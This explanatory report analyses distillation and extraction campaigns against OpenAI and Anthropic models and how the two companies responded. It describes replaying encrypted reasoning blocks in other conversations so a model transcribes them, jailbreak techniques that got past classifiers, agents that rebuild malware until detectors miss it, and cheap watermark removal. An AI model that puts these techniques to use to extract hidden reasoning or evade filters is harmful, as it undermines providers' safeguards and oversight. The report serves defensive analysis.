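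OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from customers, but a model may need that reasoning again later in the conversation. To avoid storing it, OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The customer can't read the block, but OpenAI's system can decrypt it for the model. The operators' methods included copying a block from one conversation into another and asking the model there to transcribe it.

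The operators never had to break the encryption, because the service had the key and would decrypt an encrypted block of reasoning even in a conversation that hadn't produced it.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July. It peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern. OpenAI had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that the wider cluster contained over 15,000 users.

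At the peak, each user sent an average of about four of these requests, so a per-account limit would have been useless. OpenAI shut the campaign down nearly four weeks after it began and three or four days after it peaked. It is hard to judge whether that was fast enough, because OpenAI said the attempts did not necessarily succeed and published no success rate.

OpenAI attributes a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but isn't sure that all the operators were working together. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Moonshot had denied in July using distillation to create its Kimi K3 model.

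Independent researchers were working on a related attack at the same time. In early July they gave encrypted reasoning from leading models to weaker models from the same companies, and the weaker models wrote it out in plain text. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reported the problem to the companies. If two groups can find closely related flaws in the same month, a provider can't count on a flaw staying unknown while it puts off a fix.

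### Attackers who automate the cycle

Attackers can also use AI to respond faster to a new defence. In the clearest case, which comes from ordinary hacking, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used Claude in operations against government and defence organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

Hackers have traditionally used a malicious program until security companies learned to recognise it, then spent time and money building another. This group had AI agents check whether security products detected its programs. If a program was detected, the agents modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it, then prepared it for use.

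These products protect computers rather than language models, but the method would work against any fixed detector that an attacker can test against. The detector still works on the day the defender installs it, but the defender loses the quiet period that used to follow while the attacker rebuilt. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", evade detections faster than defenders can write them.

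### How long people need to beat a filter

Contests measure effort more clearly than campaigns do, because the organiser knows roughly how long people tried. Participants in the bounty contest on Anthropic's prototype classifiers found no universal jailbreak. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025) reports that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, while Sharma and colleagues' paper estimates 4,720.

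A contest without a winner gives only a lower limit on the time needed. If successes arrive at a constant average rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

If attacks succeed at a constant average rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing no successes in T hours is e^(−rT), which is 5% when rT equals 3. A result of no successes in 3,000 hours is therefore compatible with an average of one success per 1,000 hours. With no successes in 4,720 hours, the limit rises to about 1,600 hours per success. The final version of the classifiers went 1,736 hours without a successful attack, which rules out only averages below about 580 hours per success. It may well be the stronger system, but attackers have spent less time on it.

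How the hours were divided also matters. Most of the 183 participants presumably spent a few days on the prototype, since the average was between 16 and 26 hours. One specialist who worked for a year and built on each failure might get further in the same total time. Experts outside the bounty programme broke one of the later versions. The prototype was also too strict for ordinary use.

Even so, attacks now take more effort. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* reports that well-known jailbreaks failed against the classifiers, though they had worked on unprotected models. The attackers who made progress disguised harmful terms as harmless ones or buried the request in irrelevant detail. In Anthropic's automated test, the classifiers raised the average number of attempts per success from about 1.2 to 23. Across the later versions that Cunningham and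 colleagues tested, people needed about 124,000 attempts for each serious attack, compared with about 53,000 for the original design.

Attacks on watermarks and token probabilities can be much cheaper. Training a paraphraser to remove watermarks, learning a watermark's rule, and recovering the final layers of two small OpenAI models each cost less than $50.

One reason for the difference is where the attacker can practise. Diaa and colleagues' attacker trains locally, against watermarks made with keys the attacker generates, so the provider can't observe the training. Someone attacking a filter on a commercial service has to send every attempt to the provider. This slows the attack only if the provider monitors the attempts, so that it can study the failures, close the account and change the filter.

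### What Anthropic changed

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that, after making three changes, it had cut the amount of data copiers were harvesting by 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this means they were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

The first is where reasoning can be reused. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that only the organisation that made the original request can use a reasoning trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Older models, which have weaker protection, can no longer read traces from newer ones. With two of the newest models, API accounts opened since 31 August also can't alter certain earlier parts of a conversation. Ordinary code enforces these rules, as it does the exact-match check that Deep and colleagues tested, so an attacker can't get around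 them by persuading the model to ignore them.

Anthropic also added a two-stage classifier to detect direct and indirect attempts to extract reasoning. Internal and external testers attacked it, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a business that sends 10,000 requests a day could still have up to ten wrongly blocked.

Finally, Anthropic made failed copying attempts more expensive. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. If a blocked request costs as much as a successful one and 1% succeed, a copier pays for an average of 100 requests per trace. Honest customers can also be charged when their requests are blocked. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*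 reports that several developers also had to rewrite software to fit the new restrictions.

Anthropic measured the fall in extraction on its own service, and nobody has audited the result. It can count only the extraction it detects, so the figures presumably omit any attack that escaped its detectors. It also acknowledges that it has not yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system and doesn't know how long the protection will last.

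A reduction of this size may still leave a useful amount of data. If a campaign as large as MiniMax's lost 99% of its 13 million exchanges, 130,000 would remain, and at the 90% end of the range 1.3 million would. The figure of 130,000 is close to the size of the whole DeepSeek campaign, and to the 100,000 to 200,000 answers that Sander and colleagues and Pan and colleagues used to train their student models. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic counts reasoning tokens instead of exchanges and a company copying a leading model would want far more data than a laboratory experiment does.

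### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published its own results in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes an adaptive test with automated red-teaming, where software attacks the system and adjusts to its responses. The test compared GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra under updated ones. The success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

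The drop was about 270-fold for earlier requests but only about 25-fold for current ones. The design of the defences may explain the difference. OpenAI now ties each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it, and older models can't read the reasoning at all. An attacker can therefore no longer move a block to a place where a model might reveal it.

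That protection does not help while the model is still working on a request, because the model needs access to its own reasoning. At that stage, OpenAI relies on training the model to refuse extraction requests and on classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, including data it sends to other software. Like any defence based on recognising meaning, these make mistakes.

A 0.9% success rate still does little to stop someone who wants a single trace. If attempts were independent, a person making 100 of them would succeed at least once about 60% of the time, almost the same as in the example at the start of this section. The change affects a copier much more, because each trace from a current request would take about 110 requests instead of four or five, and each trace from an earlier request about 500 instead of two. A campaign on the scale of July's would need far more traffic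 to collect the same data, which would also make it easier to detect.

The test was fairer than replaying old attacks, but its results are averages over six attacking models. If each made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.9% could mean that five always failed and the sixth succeeded 5.4% of the time, and a real attacker would use the sixth. Human attackers may do better still, as they did against the filters Nasr and colleagues tested. OpenAI also changed the model and the safeguards together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

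The one piece of outside evidence is that the researchers who extracted reasoning in July could no longer launch the same attacks after the companies acknowledged their report. This confirms that the known route was closed, but it doesn't show how well the new defences would withstand an attack designed for them.

It is also uncertain how much a copier loses without the full reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw only what customers see, including summaries. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the copy trained on summaries did better with less computing. OpenAI still concludes that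 hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. But the result fits Javaheri and colleagues' finding that summaries can be nearly as useful as full traces once a student gets further training.

### Fast bans and slow repairs

Both companies can close accounts much faster than they can repair a design. OpenAI ended the July campaign within days of its peak, but GPT-6.2, which ties reasoning to its conversation, came out on 17 November, nearly four months later. OpenAI had closed at least one route by the end of September, but it still had to extend the same protections to versions of its models that partner companies host.

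Attackers also make some changes quickly and others slowly. MiniMax's campaign moved to a new model within a day, but the shift from asking Claude to reconstruct its reasoning to replaying encrypted reasoning seems to have taken months. Anthropic described the older method in February, and OpenAI first observed the newer one in July. The attackers may have switched sooner, since these dates only show when defenders reported or noticed each method.

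Bans delay a copying campaign but don't end it. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, and the pace rose noticeably over the summer. If copiers gave up after losing their accounts, the number would keep falling.

### Relayed questions and bought logs

Copiers can also make their traffic look more ordinary. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's September report found that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, on average fewer than six requests per account per day. Real people wrote these requests, so the requests were presumably more varied than the repetitive prompts that gave away the earlier campaigns.

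Companies that relay questions to someone else's model, such as proxy services and app makers, can also keep the answers. Someone copying the model could buy logs of those conversations and train on them without sending the provider any requests. The new safeguards offer little protection against this, because classifiers and bans act on requests, and an honest customer may have made these requests months earlier for an ordinary reason.

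A copier who buys logs can't choose the questions, and the logs would normally contain answers and summaries but not the hidden reasoning. Any watermark in the answers would also remain in the logs, so a provider might still find traces of it in a student model trained on them, though a watermark that uses a context of several tokens leaves little trace. The provider can forbid resale in its contracts but has to rely on resellers and cloud platforms to enforce the ban.

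The table lists the main figures on speed and cost. They measure different things, from a laboratory attack on a small model to a company's account of its own service, so they are better for comparing orders of magnitude than for ranking defences. The last two rows are calculated from OpenAI's success rates.

| Target | What the figure measures | Time or cost | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
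| Text watermarks | Training a paraphraser to remove them | Under $10, about 7 hours | Diaa and colleagues |
| Text watermark with a constant key | Queries to learn its rule | $42 | Jovanović and colleagues |
| OpenAI's ada and babbage | Recovering the final layer | Under $20 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Claude | Moving a copying campaign to a new model | Within 24 hours | Anthropic |
| Claude | Banning accounts after a campaign starts | Under 2 hours in some cases | Anthropic, reported by KultureGeek |
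| Claude's prototype classifiers | Effort without a universal jailbreak | Over 3,000 hours | Anthropic, reported by SecurityInfoWatch |
| OpenAI's hidden reasoning | From a campaign's peak to its disruption | 3 to 4 days | OpenAI, reported by Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI's reasoning from an earlier request | Average attempts per success, before and after new safeguards | About 2, then 500 | OpenAI |
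| OpenAI's reasoning from the current request | Average attempts per success, before and after new safeguards | About 4, then 110 | OpenAI, reported by OKDIARIO |
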